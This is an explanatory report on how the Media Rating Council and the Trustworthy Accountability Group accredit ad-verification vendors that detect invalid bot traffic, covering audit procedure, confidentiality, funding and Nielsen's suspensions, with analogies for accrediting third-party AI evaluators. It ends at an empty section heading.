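# Lessons from ad verification accreditation for third-party AI evaluation bodies

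## How online ads are counted, checked and accredited

In ad verification, an advertiser hires an outside company, called a verification vendor, to check whether its online ads appeared, where they appeared, and whether people or automated programs (bots) loaded them. Few advertisers can check this themselves or judge how well the vendor has done it. Two American non-profit bodies, the Media Rating Council (MRC) and the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), therefore vouch for companies in the industry. Organisations that test other companies' AI models present the same problem, since most people who rely on their findings cannot repeat the tests. The advertising industry has used one solution since the mid-2010s, so there is now a record to examine.

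### From page load to invoice

Advertisers buy much of the ad space on websites and in apps through automated auctions, one for each chance to show an ad. In June 2026 IAB Tech Lab, which writes the industry's technical specifications, published an agreed account of how these auctions work. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (2026) summarises it for marketers.

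When someone opens a page on a recipe site, the site's ad server, the software that decides what fills each ad slot, first looks for a campaign sold by the site's own staff. If there is none, a request goes out, commonly to several selling platforms at once. A selling platform (supply-side platform, or SSP) offers ad space on behalf of publishers. It checks that the request comes from a party entitled to sell the slot, may add data about the audience, and forwards the request to buying platforms. A buying platform (demand-side platform, or DSP) acts for advertisers. It compares the slot with their campaigns and returns a bid or nothing. The selling platform rejects bids that arrive late or break the publisher's rules, picks a winner and sends it to the ad server.

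An ad that wins that auction may still never appear, because the ad server may give the slot to another campaign or the visitor may leave before anything loads. Chartboost's *Open RTB 2.6 Bid Response Specifications*, written for companies that bid on a mobile ad exchange, describes two signals. The first is a win notice, which is "not necessarily indicative of a delivered, viewed, or billable ad." The device sends the second once the ad has appeared. An impression is one counted display of an ad, and advertisers usually pay per thousand impressions. Under the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), an impression can be counted once the ad has loaded and the browser has started to draw it, even if nobody has looked at it.

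After impressions are tallied, a verification vendor or the platform's own measurement system removes those that should not count, and in principle the advertiser pays for the rest. Most companies along the chain also compare their billing records every month and settle the differences.

### What makes an impression invalid

Invalid traffic (IVT) is ad activity that should not be counted. The Media Rating Council (MRC) deliberately defines it broadly, as any activity that fails "certain quality or completeness criteria" or otherwise does not represent legitimate traffic. The MRC divides IVT into two kinds.

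General invalid traffic (GIVT) is invalid traffic that a measurer can find with lists and simple checks. The standard example is a web crawler that identifies itself. Every browser or program sends a website a line of text, called the user agent, that identifies it, and the industry keeps a shared list of user agents that belong to bots. Visits from certain data centres also count as GIVT, because the machines at those internet addresses are servers that no person is browsing from.

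Sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) is disguised as human activity or otherwise hidden well enough that finding it takes advanced analysis, several sources of evidence and often human investigators. It includes page views from a home computer controlled by malware, whose IP address and browser look like those of an ordinary household. It also includes traffic from a site or app whose operator falsifies its identity so that buyers believe they are bidding for space somewhere else.

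The line between general and sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) depends more on how the traffic is detected than on the nature of the bot. The MRC expects techniques to move from the sophisticated category to the general one as shared lists come to cover them, and it lets vendors class data-centre traffic as sophisticated if they needed sophisticated methods to find it. Reported SIVT can therefore fall because a list got longer, even if the bots' behaviour hasn't changed. Comparisons of rates across years or vendors need to account for this.

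Every digital measurer that the Media Rating Council (MRC) accredits must detect and remove general invalid traffic (GIVT). Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) is voluntary but strongly encouraged, and vendors can seek separate accreditation for it. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) states that a material amount of SIVT very likely escapes detection.

Invalid traffic is not always fraud. The MRC avoids the word "fraud" because it is a legal term that implies intent, and a measurer often cannot tell from the traffic what anyone intended. For example, a program that archives web pages for researchers also loads the ads on those pages. Nobody runs it to collect ad money, but an advertiser has no reason to pay for its visits. PPC Land's *Invalid traffic* gives another example, the second click in an accidental double-click.

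People can also produce invalid traffic, as they do in click farms, where an organiser directs many workers to view or click on ads. Partly for this reason, the MRC forbids vendors to label the traffic left after filtering as "human". Some fraud involves no invalid traffic. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* mentions, for example, vendors that bill for ads they never served. The percentage of invalid traffic is therefore a poor estimate of the money stolen, and can be too high or too low.

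### Before the bid and after the ad

Vendors can look for invalid traffic at two points. Pre-bid detection classifies a visitor before anyone buys the ad. Post-serve filtration removes invalid impressions from the count after the ad is served.

Pre-bid detection depends on evidence from earlier visits. Vendors place small pieces of code on web pages and inside ads to record visitors' internet addresses, user agents and device identifiers. When later analysis marks a visitor as a bot, the vendor adds its details to a file or database, which it updates within minutes. A selling or buying platform handling a new request can look up the visitor there, but it may skip the lookup, or check only the address or only the device. The Media Rating Council stresses that the vendor supplies a classification and the platform decides whether to bid or to serve the ad. A bot may therefore receive an ad because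 the vendor missed it or because a platform did not look it up, and it is hard to tell from outside which happened.

Buyers want pre-bid detection because it can stop them from spending money on bots. It also keeps revenue from sites that live off bot traffic. But the MRC does not require it, and advises caution in its standard. A bot operator whose requests suddenly stop winning ads can tell that the bots were detected, and can send out slightly different versions until one gets through. Removing bot traffic after the ad is delivered reveals less to the operator, who sees the ad arrive as usual. Pre-bid detection also has less information to work with, so it tends to produce a probability, whereas code delivered with the ad can observe the impression itself.

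This reasoning is weaker for a bot that announces its own name. Its operator isn't trying to avoid detection, and the platforms could screen it out with the public list alone. The MRC accepts that blocking bots on such lists probably carries little risk. It still worries that vendors' pre-bid verdicts usually mix general and sophisticated signals, so someone could use even a well-known bot to probe the vendors' detection.

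Accredited services must perform post-serve filtration, which produces three counts. For a campaign with 1,000,000 impressions at $5 per thousand, the gross count is the full million. If the vendor finds 20,000 general invalid impressions, the net count is 980,000. If it finds a further 10,000 sophisticated invalid impressions, the "total net" count is 970,000. The difference between the gross and total net counts is worth $150.

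Heavy pre-bid blocking can distort these counts by making the delivered traffic look cleaner, because visitors whom a platform turns away before the bid never become impressions. The MRC requires measurers to disclose this effect where it is material. Counts can also be distorted when impressions carry too little information for any verdict. Accredited services must publish a decision rate, the share of impressions on which they could reach a verdict. In the MRC's example, which PPC Land reproduces, 85 of 100 impressions yield enough information, so the decision rate is 85 percent. The other 15 are unknown, and the vendor may not assume that they are valid.

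Vendors normally report sophisticated invalid traffic only as a campaign total, because a list of the individual impressions they caught would show bot operators how they caught them. The advertiser knows how many impressions failed but may not know which ones, and has to trust the vendor's classification.

Advertisers may still be billed for invalid traffic that has been subtracted from the counts. The MRC's standard requires known GIVT to be removed from the counts used for payment, so the $100 in the example should never be billed. The standard asks for SIVT to be reported separately, so the terms of the deal determine whether the advertiser pays the other $50. But the MRC audits measurement and says it has no insight into billing. Billing practice varies by seller. For search ads, according to PPC Land, Google does not charge for invalid activity it detects before issuing an invoice,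 and it credits later invoices for activity it detects afterward.

### Who sells the checks, and who vouches for them

DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and HUMAN are among the best-known verification vendors. They sell post-serve measurement and pre-bid classifications, and some also sell tools that help publishers sort the visitors on their own pages. Many vendors also check the content around an ad, so that an airline's ad does not run beside news of a crash. Some brands told Adalytics, a research company, that they were paying several million dollars a year for bot avoidance alone. The MRC describes Adalytics as positioning itself as a competitor to many of the vendors it writes about.

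The Media Rating Council began in 1963 and originally dealt with broadcast ratings. Its members are media companies, advertisers, agencies and trade associations. The council writes measurement standards but does no measuring itself. An outside accounting firm audits a vendor against those standards at the vendor's expense, and the council then grants or withholds accreditation. According to PPC Land, accreditation covers specific metrics in a specific environment rather than the whole company, so a vendor may be accredited to count impressions on one platform but not for another product with a similar name.

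Trade associations of American advertisers, ad agencies and digital media companies announced a newer scheme, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), in 2014 to give buyers some assurance about the companies they were dealing with. According to PPC Land, TAG certifies whole companies within a stated market, and a company that passes may display a seal, such as one for anti-fraud work. Advertisers, publishers, platforms and verification vendors can all apply. In most markets, TAG's anti-fraud rules require filtering that meets the MRC's standard.

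### The matching layers in AI

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI models or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. Like a verification vendor, it reports on somebody else's product to people who mostly cannot check for themselves. Three kinds of judgement are easy to confuse here.

Evaluating a model checks the model itself, for instance whether it will help a novice break into a computer network under certain test conditions. Certifying a developer checks an organisation's practices, such as whether it tests before each release or keeps a record of incidents. Accrediting an evaluator checks whether the tester's methods detect what they are supposed to detect and whether it is free to publish an unwelcome result. One check can succeed while another fails, since a well-run developer can still release a dangerous model and a competent evaluator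 can test the wrong model.

TAG fits this scheme only partly. It gives seals to sellers and platforms as well as to vendors, so part of its work is closer to certifying developers than to accrediting evaluators. The last row of the table is also a looser match than the others, because an advertiser is a paying customer who can change vendors or withhold its budget, while the public has no contract with an AI evaluator and usually no say in choosing one.

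| Role | Online advertising | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the product under scrutiny | Ad seller | AI developer |
| Checks the product | Verification vendor | AI evaluator |
| Vouches for the checker | MRC or TAG | Accreditor of evaluators |
| Relies on the result | Advertiser | The public |

Accreditation in advertising may have reduced invalid traffic, entrenched conflicts of interest, or both. The same rules can force every vendor to remove obvious bots and make permanent an arrangement in which vendors pay for their own audits. A reduction in invalid traffic is harder to establish, because most of the figures come from the vendors whose work the accreditors approve.

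## How the Media Rating Council audits a measurement service

The Media Rating Council accredits online measurement services using a procedure that the American broadcasting industry set up in the 1960s for radio and television ratings. The value of that accreditation to an advertiser depends on what the auditors examine and how much of their work people outside the council can see.

### Origins and membership

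In 1960 Oren Harris, an Arkansas congressman who chaired the House commerce committee, opened an investigation into the accuracy of broadcast ratings. Public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. The committee considered federal regulation but decided against it, concluding in its January 1966 report that a law would burden the government and would probably achieve no more than "effective industry regulation" could.

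By then the industry had founded its own body, the Broadcast Rating Council, which later took its present name. The council gives 1963 as its founding year, and its first standards took effect in March 1964. Having competitors jointly judge their suppliers raises an antitrust question, but the Justice Department reviewed the plan in July 1964 and found no violation. Much of what is public about the council's internal procedure comes from its chief executive, George Ivie. In *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie*, Ivie (2009) described the procedure to a House committee examining a dispute over radio ratings, and argued that any other body would struggle to replace the council.

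Audits are voluntary because Congress chose not to legislate. A vendor can sell measurement for years without applying for one, and its main reason to apply is that customers may prefer audited numbers.

The Media Rating Council's *Membership* page puts the board at about 170 people, up from about 115 in 2009. Every member company appoints a director. A company can also hold several memberships, each with its own vote, as Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* explains. Companies whose sole purpose is measurement, such as Nielsen, cannot join, which stops them from voting on themselves or their rivals. The "sole purpose" wording allows a company to join if it sells advertising and also measures it. Under a separate rule for such conflicts, a member with a vested interest in a case may attend the review but not vote.

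Measurement companies help write the standards. The working group behind the 2020 invalid-traffic standard included DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, along with Google, Facebook and two of the big accounting firms. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Standards Setting Participant Policy* (2026) requires participants to follow the council's code of conduct and compensate it for the resources it commits.

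### From application to decision

The Media Rating Council requires a pre-audit of every first-time applicant with a digital product, such as a company that detects bots in mobile apps. Under the council's *MRC Policy Updates* (2023), the company must first declare that it intends in good faith to complete a full audit. It can restrict the pre-audit findings to itself, the accountants and the council's staff, but if it then withdraws, the staff may show them to a committee of members. The council publicly lists applicants as "in process", although a first-time applicant may delay the listing until it has discussed the pre-audit with the staff and the accountants.

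The company must give the council complete information about its methods. It must also describe them to its customers, along with known errors and the limits of its data. A bot-detection vendor can keep the customer version general, since a detailed one would help bot operators.

Independent accountants then audit the service and repeat the audit every year. They follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, under which an accountant examines another party's claims against stated criteria and gives an opinion on them. Here, the criteria are the council's published standards. According to the Media Rating Council, auditors inspect code, test internal controls, analyse data and run "designed activity testing" in live systems.

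The accountants send the vendor a draft, and the vendor can respond to the findings. Ivie says the finished report may run to 400 pages. A committee of member companies reads it and discusses it with the accountants. MediaPost's *Measurement Quality Through Accreditation* notes that many of these members may be the vendor's own clients. They have good reason to want accurate numbers, but they may also be reluctant to discredit a service that their contracts depend on. Buyers and sellers of advertising sit on the same committees, and a strict filter saves buyers money but reduces sellers' revenue.

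The council's staff makes a recommendation to the committee, which then votes. This advisory vote goes to the executive director, then the standing committee for that medium, and finally the board, which alone can grant or refuse accreditation. If the executive director disagrees with the committees, he or she must call a board meeting to discuss the disagreement. The board can also suspend or withdraw accreditation, as it did with Nielsen's television ratings in 2021.

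The public learns the decision and its scope. The council cannot discuss the audit findings unless the vendor and the accountants both agree, and every member signs a confidentiality agreement. According to the Media Rating Council's *Benefits of Membership* page, these rules prevent ad agencies from sharing findings with non-members. An agency may therefore have read about a vendor's weaknesses in detail but be unable to tell a client who is about to hire that vendor.

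Ivie defended the secrecy by saying that publication could expose patented or proprietary techniques. That concern is fair, and stronger for bot detection than for radio diaries. But the secrecy means most advertisers learn only whether a service is accredited and for which metrics. The council also controls how vendors advertise the result. Its *Accreditation Representation Policy* (2024) bars them from naming the accounting firm, a rule it attributes to the firms themselves, and from mentioning competitors in announcements.

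### Who pays, and how much

The vendor pays for its audit but does not choose the auditor. In the Media Rating Council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), the board reaffirmed that the council alone selects and engages the accountants, and that they must be independent of the vendor. The arrangement therefore differs from auditee-pays, in which the audited organisation both chooses and pays its auditor. It does not settle whether payment alone can bias an audit.

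Public figures on the price of an audit are poor. AdExchanger's *An Update on Nielsen's Re-Accreditation Journey and What's Next for the MRC* reported in late 2021 that one audit can take thousands of hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because even 2,000 hours for $90,000 comes to $45 an hour, which is very cheap for a large accounting firm. Either the hours include the vendor's own staff, or a big audit costs more than reported. The council tells prospective members only that vendors fund the reports "at significant cost".

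Ivie told Congress that the council takes no money from vendors beyond the direct cost of the audits and is funded by its members' dues, which were then $12,500 a year, or half that for companies with revenue below $10 million. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Media Rating Council Inc* show revenue of $3.17 million and expenses of $3.27 million for 2024, and about two-thirds of the spending was on pay. The council says it audits about 110 products, so its whole budget comes to roughly $30,000 per product, which also has to cover writing standards. An organisation of that size depends on the accountants for most of the technical scrutiny.

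### The invalid-traffic standard

The council issued its invalid traffic standard on 31 October 2015 and revised it in June 2020, giving already accredited services a year to comply. Every accredited digital service has to run the general checks, even one that counts ads and claims no expertise in bots.

| General check | What the service removes |
|---|---|
| Bot list | Visits from crawlers on the industry's shared list |
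| Data-centre addresses | Visits from servers known to send invalid traffic, including at least those hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| User agent | Visits from software that does not identify itself as a known browser |
| Activity limits | Actions that come too fast, too often or in other abnormal patterns |
| Pre-loading | Pages that a browser fetched in advance and nobody opened |
| Ad size | Ads delivered at 0×0 or 1×1 pixels |
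| Display ability | Impressions credited to a device that cannot show images |

The checks on ad size and display ability were new in 2020. A service may use its own lists instead of the shared ones if it can show auditors that they work at least as well. It also has to count real people who look like bots, such as an employee whose company sends all web traffic through a data centre.

The standard splits invalid traffic into two classes partly to keep vendors' figures comparable. Two vendors that apply the same lists to the same campaign should arrive at similar net counts. Methods for detecting sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) are secret and differ between vendors, so requiring every service to use them would make the counts differ. The Media Rating Council does require SIVT filtering for audience measurement, which reports who saw an ad, and for attribution, which credits ads with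 sales or other results. Without that filtering, bots would be reported as people of a particular age and sex, or credited with purchases.

A vendor that seeks SIVT accreditation must cover every kind of sophisticated invalid traffic that applies to what it measures, and cannot win approval by being good at only one or two. The standard gives fifteen examples, from infected home computers to ads stacked invisibly on top of one another.

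### Why blocking can teach bot operators

The council worries that pre-bid blocking alerts bot operators, and this risk grows if operators experiment systematically. An operator could send two batches of requests that differ in one feature, such as how the fake browser reports its screen size, and drop that feature if only the batch with it stops winning ads. In its standard, the council warns that operators could use such comparisons to design traffic that defeats detection. It rates the danger higher when a selling platform relies on a single vendor, presumably because the operator then knows whose filter produced each refusal.

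Besides ordinary removal after delivery, the standard describes an intermediate method. The vendor marks a request as invalid before the bid, the platform serves the ad anyway, and the vendor subtracts it later. This hides the detection, but the advertiser has by then paid to show an ad to a bot.

The reasoning is plausible, but the standard's passages on blocking include no measurement of how quickly blocked bots adapt. A request can also fail because of price or an exhausted budget, so an operator would need many attempts to tell a block from an ordinary loss, though a bot network can easily make that many.

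The 2020 text is also milder than the council's later account of it. It permits blocking if the vendor also filters after delivery, and suggests that the two together "can be particularly effective". In April 2025, during a dispute over ads served to bots that identified themselves as bots, the council wrote that its standards discourage pre-bid filtration "in several instances".

### Auditing against an unknown total

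In audits of sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) detection, auditors examine how the vendor decides whether traffic is invalid. They cannot calculate what share of the bots the vendor caught, because nobody has a complete list of the bots that visited a campaign.

The vendor must assess the threats it faces at least once a year, separately for websites, mobile apps and internet-connected televisions, and tie each risk to a specific control. It must have evidence for every detection rule and keep that evidence for a year after it changes or retires the rule. It also keeps samples of traffic it believes is legitimate, to estimate how often it filters out real people's traffic. When it discovers a new kind of invalid traffic, it must look back over at least the previous 14 days, if it still has the data, and tell customers about any material error in figures already reported. The standard also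 encourages SIVT vendors to set traps for bots.

Auditors can use all this to judge whether a vendor follows a reasoned method and keeps it up to date. They learn much less about bots that nobody has recognised, because the evidence of missed bots comes from those that someone eventually found. The "designed activity testing" in the council's list of audit methods may partly fill this gap, if auditors generate traffic of a known type and check how the vendor classifies it. The council does not publish the test cases or the catch rates.

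The Media Rating Council has acknowledged that "it's very likely a material amount of SIVT [sophisticated invalid traffic] goes undetected". The 2020 standard generally treats an amount as material when it reaches 5 percent of reported activity. If the council was using "material" in that sense, it was conceding that undetected SIVT may make up at least that share.

The same 5 percent threshold applies to errors, and it is generous. In a campaign of 1,000,000 impressions, a vendor could miss all 30,000 invalid impressions and still fall below the threshold of 50,000. The standard directs vendors to design controls that catch smaller errors, and it lets auditors agree on a lower threshold for very large campaigns. But passing an audit does not show that a service's invalid-traffic rate is correct to within a percentage point or two.

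Audits of general invalid traffic (GIVT) are more reliable because the bot and data-centre lists provide known answers. Auditors check, over several periods, that the vendor applies these lists to the impressions it reports from live systems. They do not recheck every impression, but they provide reasonable assurance that the process works. If a vendor has separate accreditation for pre-bid detection, auditors also test whether its post-serve findings feed the files and databases it supplies to platforms, and whether those files are accurate and available.

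The audit covers only the vendor's own systems. It does not examine invoices or the decisions of buying platforms, so a vendor could pass every test while its customers kept paying for ads shown to bots.

### One accreditation letter

Ivie's (2026) letter to Google of 20 January shows how narrow a published scope can be. The board had voted to continue accrediting Ads Data Hub, a platform that advertisers and measurement vendors use to query Google's records of ad delivery. The letter covers video ads that run within other videos on YouTube and on Google's partner sites and apps. It applies to ads bought by auction through Google Ads or Display & Video 360, Google's buying platform, and shown on desktop computers, in mobile browsers or in mobile apps.

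An attached list names each approved metric. For impressions, it gives the gross count, the count after removing GIVT, the count after removing both kinds of invalid traffic, and the total invalid count. It gives the same four counts for TrueView views, Google's measure of how many people chose to watch an ad. Another dozen metrics concern viewability, meaning whether an ad was on screen long enough for someone to see it. Google's procedure for matching device identifiers in its data with those in other companies' data also passed.

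Outside vendors may pull the approved figures from Ads Data Hub. The accreditation covers that transfer but explicitly excludes the display of the figures in the vendors' own dashboards. An advertiser could therefore see an unaccredited impression count in a vendor's dashboard even though the same count is accredited on Google's screen.

Readers can infer other limits only from what the list omits. It has no entry for clicks, ads sold by reservation, or connected televisions, although people also watch YouTube on them. A missing item may belong to another Google product with its own accreditation or may never have been audited, and the letter doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how much invalid traffic Google removed or what weaknesses the accountants found.

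In an addendum to the letter, Ivie confirms that compliance with the council's invalid-traffic standard also satisfies two requirements of the anti-fraud programme run by the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), the industry's other accreditor: filtering known fraudulent domains and filtering data-centre addresses. Google can thus use one audit to meet parts of both schemes. This saves work, but TAG's approval involves no second examination of the service on those two points.

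### Auditing the vendors' own AI

Vendors have used machine learning to spot invalid traffic for years, and the 2020 standard already contains rules for it. A vendor must train a model on one set of data and evaluate it on another. It must also disclose where the model performs worse, for example on small samples, and have trained staff review the model's decisions. The Media Rating Council collected these and similar rules in its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), issued in July as interim guidance. The document maps seven existing rulebooks onto nine principles, including explainability and reliability. Auditors already apply these rules to vendors' models.

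The council acknowledges that the rulebooks define no metrics in some areas and set no specific minimum requirements for vendors in others. Until there are new rules, it suggests questions that customers can ask their vendors, including what a model's developers treated as the "truth" when they built it. That question is hard to answer for bot detection, because vendors can label a bot in their training data only if someone has already identified it.

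AI is also changing the traffic being measured. The guidance predicts more declared AI crawlers, more undeclared ones and bots that imitate human behaviour more closely. It also lists cases that the old definitions don't clearly cover. If a person asks an AI agent to compare running shoes and the agent loads ten pages of ads, a program did the browsing, but for someone who may well buy the shoes. The council has not yet decided how measurers should count such visits.

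In July the Media Rating Council expected to finish new AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* that the council now plans to publish a first draft for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second phase by the middle of that year, and that it gave no reason for the delay.

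## Nielsen and the power to withdraw accreditation

Accreditation disciplines a measurement company only if the accreditor is prepared to withdraw it. Withdrawal is hardest when the accreditor's own members depend on the company. For the Media Rating Council, that company is Nielsen, which measures American television and radio audiences. Nielsen's television ratings have long been the industry's currency. *Explaining currency* (Rijo, 2026) defines the term as the measurement service whose count both sides of a deal accept as official. If a network promises an advertiser a million viewers and Nielsen counts 950,000, the network owes compensation for the missing 50,000, even if they were watching.

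### The 2021 suspension

Nielsen estimated national viewing from a panel of homes with meters on their televisions. During the pandemic its staff could not visit those homes. The panel shrank and Nielsen undercounted viewing, according to Next TV's *Nielsen's National TV Ratings Service Regains Accreditation from MRC*. The council identified the undercount in May 2021. PPC Land reports that estimates of the shortfall among adults aged 18 to 49 ranged from 2 to 6 percent.

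The television networks had been pressing their case against Nielsen through their trade association, the Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), which analysed the data Nielsen had released since March 2020. The VAB accused Nielsen of "chronic underreporting" for nearly 10,000 homes, according to Daily Research News' *MRC Halts Nielsen National and Local TV Accreditation* (2021). The VAB, which represented the networks losing the money, also calculated that each ratings point of undercounting was worth about $39 million in revenue. In July it asked the council to revoke Nielsen's national accreditation, citing "multiple, major and persistent violations", according to VAB's *MRC Votes to Suspend Nielsen's National and Local Market Accreditation*.

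In August, Nielsen asked for a hiatus for its national television service, a pause of up to six months that a company can extend once. HispanicAd's *Nielsen to lose MRC accreditation in hiatus period for National Television Service* quotes George Ivie, the council's chief executive, replying that he was "compelled to note" that the service also had deep-rooted performance problems. On 1 September the board voted to suspend the service's accreditation instead. Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services* (2021) reports that the board also cancelled a hiatus it had already granted to Nielsen's local television ratings and suspended their accreditation too.

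A service loses its accredited status under either a hiatus or a suspension, so the board's choice between them mattered mainly as a signal to the market. A company requests a hiatus and can present it as time to improve its methods. The council imposes a suspension when it has documented a material breach of its standards, or operational problems that have harmed the service. The council must give 30 days' notice under its rules, and it had warned Nielsen about the national service on 12 August.

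Nielsen had to restore its panel and communicate better with clients and the council. It also had to deal with homes that watch television over broadband and have neither a pay-TV subscription nor an antenna. S&P Global (2021) reported that Nielsen acknowledged that leaving these homes out had biased its figures. Nielsen planned to add them to its local panels that October, but the council cited how it handled this change as another reason for the suspension. In TV Technology's *Networks, Nielsen React to MRC Accreditation Loss*, Nielsen's chief executive, David Kenny, said such homes made up nearly 30 percent of television households in some local markets. He also promised more quality control and a subcommittee with the council to discuss changes in method in advance.

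The repairs took longer than a hiatus would have allowed. In November 2022 an audit committee voted to keep the suspension, and the national ratings regained accreditation only in April 2023, about nineteen months after the board voted to suspend it. The local ratings and Nielsen One, the multiplatform replacement Nielsen was building, remained unaccredited.

### Trading on unaccredited numbers

The industry kept using Nielsen's ratings during the suspension. Nielsen said the suspension would not affect the usability of its data, and Kenny told AdExchanger in late 2021 that "people are relying on this as we speak". More than a year into the suspension, Broadcasting & Cable's *Suspension of Nielsen Accreditation Stays in Place as Nielsen One Launch Nears* (2022) still described Nielsen as the predominant currency for billions of dollars of advertising.

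Buyers and sellers could not switch to an accredited rival at first because Nielsen's had been the only accredited national television service, as Weissbrot noted in Campaign Asia. The council also had no legal power to stop the trade. Nielsen had ignored the council before. In May 2004, the council denied accreditation to Nielsen's local people meters after an audit, but the company still introduced them in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that summer.

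Rivals did make some gains. AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation For National TV Ratings* reports that programmers and agencies pledged to start trading on alternative currencies, and S&P Global reported that NBCUniversal used figures from iSpot, a competitor, in its 2022 negotiations with advertisers. PPC Land also credits the suspension with creating an opportunity for Comscore, another competitor. The dates weaken that link, because Comscore won accreditation for national and local television in March 2024, after Nielsen had regained its own national accreditation. Streaming had also given networks reasons to look for other suppliers, apart from the council's decision.

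A competitor can now win acceptance without the council's approval. In July 2026 the measurement company VideoAmp left the council's accreditation process, though it will reassess the decision in 2027, according to Daily Research News' *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026). Two months later a separate industry body, the U.S. Joint Industry Committee, recertified VideoAmp, Comscore and iSpot as national currencies for 2026 to 2028, according to MediaPost's *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'* (2026). These events show that Nielsen faces more competition than it did in 2021, but they do not show how much the suspension cost Nielsen.

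Nielsen nevertheless behaves as though accreditation is worth keeping. Its current national service combines the panel with larger sets of viewing data. In September 2025 the council told Nielsen that it would have to improve four things to stay accredited, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC Accredited Nielsen National Big Data*:

- It needed an independent source for its estimates of the total population that could be watching.
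- Its models had to assign viewing to the right age and sex groups more accurately.
- The weighting of its data had to become simpler and produce smaller errors.
- Its panel had to include more people from underrepresented groups, such as Spanish-dominant viewers.

In February 2026 Nielsen adopted an independent survey for the population estimates, so a warning may have achieved on that point what a suspension was meant to, with less disruption.

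### Four radio markets, and eighteen more

Nielsen measures radio in the largest American markets with the portable people meter, a device that panel members carry to detect the stations they hear. The council accredits these ratings one market at a time. In September 2026 it revoked accreditation for Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and denied it to eighteen other markets (Jacobson, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*, 2026). It announced the decisions on 16 October (Spot and Web, *Radio USA, MRC revoca l'accreditamento Nielsen PPM in quattro mercati*, 2026).

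Only four of the 22 markets lost accreditation. The other eighteen were already unaccredited, so the combined total overstates the sanction. The Media Rating Council's *Nielsen Audio PPM Accreditation Letter* (2024) had listed 28 accredited markets, including all four. The consequences may still reach beyond radio, because Nielsen also uses the meter to help estimate how many people watch a television together, according to MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026).

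The audit findings are confidential, so it is unclear what went wrong in the four markets. Shrinking or unbalanced panels are a reasonable guess. *Media Ratings Council To Monitor Eight PPM Markets For Performance Declines* (Venta, 2022) reported that the council put eight markets under closer monitoring in 2022 after their panels had declined, but Baltimore was the only one of the four on that list.

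Nielsen's response to an earlier loss of accreditation suggests how it treats these decisions. In 2025 the council revoked Nielsen's accreditation in seven smaller radio markets, including Reno and Trenton, where listeners record what they hear in diaries. The council gave no reason, according to Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets*, and Nielsen replied that its measurement "remains the currency". In July 2026 Nielsen paused accreditation for the whole diary service for six months while it updated its methods, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus* (2026).

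The council has been making such decisions about radio for years. In early 2012 Arbitron, which then ran the people meter service and which Nielsen later bought, disclosed that it had lost accreditation in five markets, according to HispanicAd's *Media Rating Council withdraws accreditation in five Portable People Meter radio markets* (2012). Four of the five, including Cleveland and Salt Lake City, were accredited again by 2024. In 2018 the council withdrew San Francisco's accreditation in the same round of decisions in which it accredited five other markets, as RAMP's *MRC Grants New PPM Markets, Pulls San Fran* reports. The council also withheld accreditation from the December 2016 reports for 26 markets after a connectivity failure, because it considered Nielsen's explanation incomplete, according to Radio World. Nielsen maintained that the month's sample had performed normally.

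### The digital record

In digital advertising, by contrast, no verification vendor is publicly known to have involuntarily lost its Media Rating Council accreditation for detecting invalid traffic. The council's lists of decisions for July to September 2024 and for each quarter from April 2025 to March 2026 include several digital services that lost or failed to gain accreditation. In each case, the council attributes the outcome to the company's own withdrawal.

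| Company and service | Council's action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| XR, viewability of video ads | Denied | September 2024 |
| Snap, ad metrics on desktop websites | Denied | September 2025 |
| GumGum, brand safety | Revoked | September 2025 |
| Meta, brand safety on Facebook and Instagram | Revoked | September 2025 |
| TikTok | Removed from process | December 2025 |
| Integral Ad Science, attention and in-game measurement | Removed from process | January 2026 |

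None of these services exists mainly to detect bots. Over the same period, the council continued the accreditation of HUMAN and Pixalate for detecting both general and sophisticated invalid traffic. Five quarterly lists cover only a small part of the council's history, so an older or intervening list could contain an exception. But the trade press would have reported a major bot-detection company's forced loss of accreditation, as it reported Nielsen's losses.

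The council's lists are easy to misread because the council uses "revoked" for both Meta's decision to leave and its own action against Nielsen in Philadelphia. Someone who counted the revocations without reading the notes would conclude that the council is strict with digital companies.

Not every withdrawal can be assumed innocent, because a company that expects to fail after reading its draft audit can leave before any committee votes. It might also leave because the audit costs too much or because it is about to retire the product. Readers cannot tell from the lists which reason applied. Meta gained accreditation for brand safety in its Facebook and Instagram feeds in June 2025 and had withdrawn by September, with no reason given in the entries. For TikTok and Integral Ad Science, the council went slightly further and cited a "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit", but it did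 not explain why the companies lacked that intent.

Confidentiality makes the public record incomplete. When the council withdrew accreditation from Nielsen's television diary markets around 2010, Anthony Torrieri, one of its senior officials, declined to explain the decision because the information was for members only. Next TV's *Media Rating Council Yanks Accreditation for Nielsen Diary Markets* cited unnamed insiders, who said that a new way of recruiting homes had left samples too small in two quarters of 2009. Problems that a vendor fixes during an audit may never become public. The absence of forced withdrawals among digital vendors could therefore mean that the audits work well and vendors correct their faults in time, or that the audits rarely find serious faults.

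### Why the council acted against Nielsen

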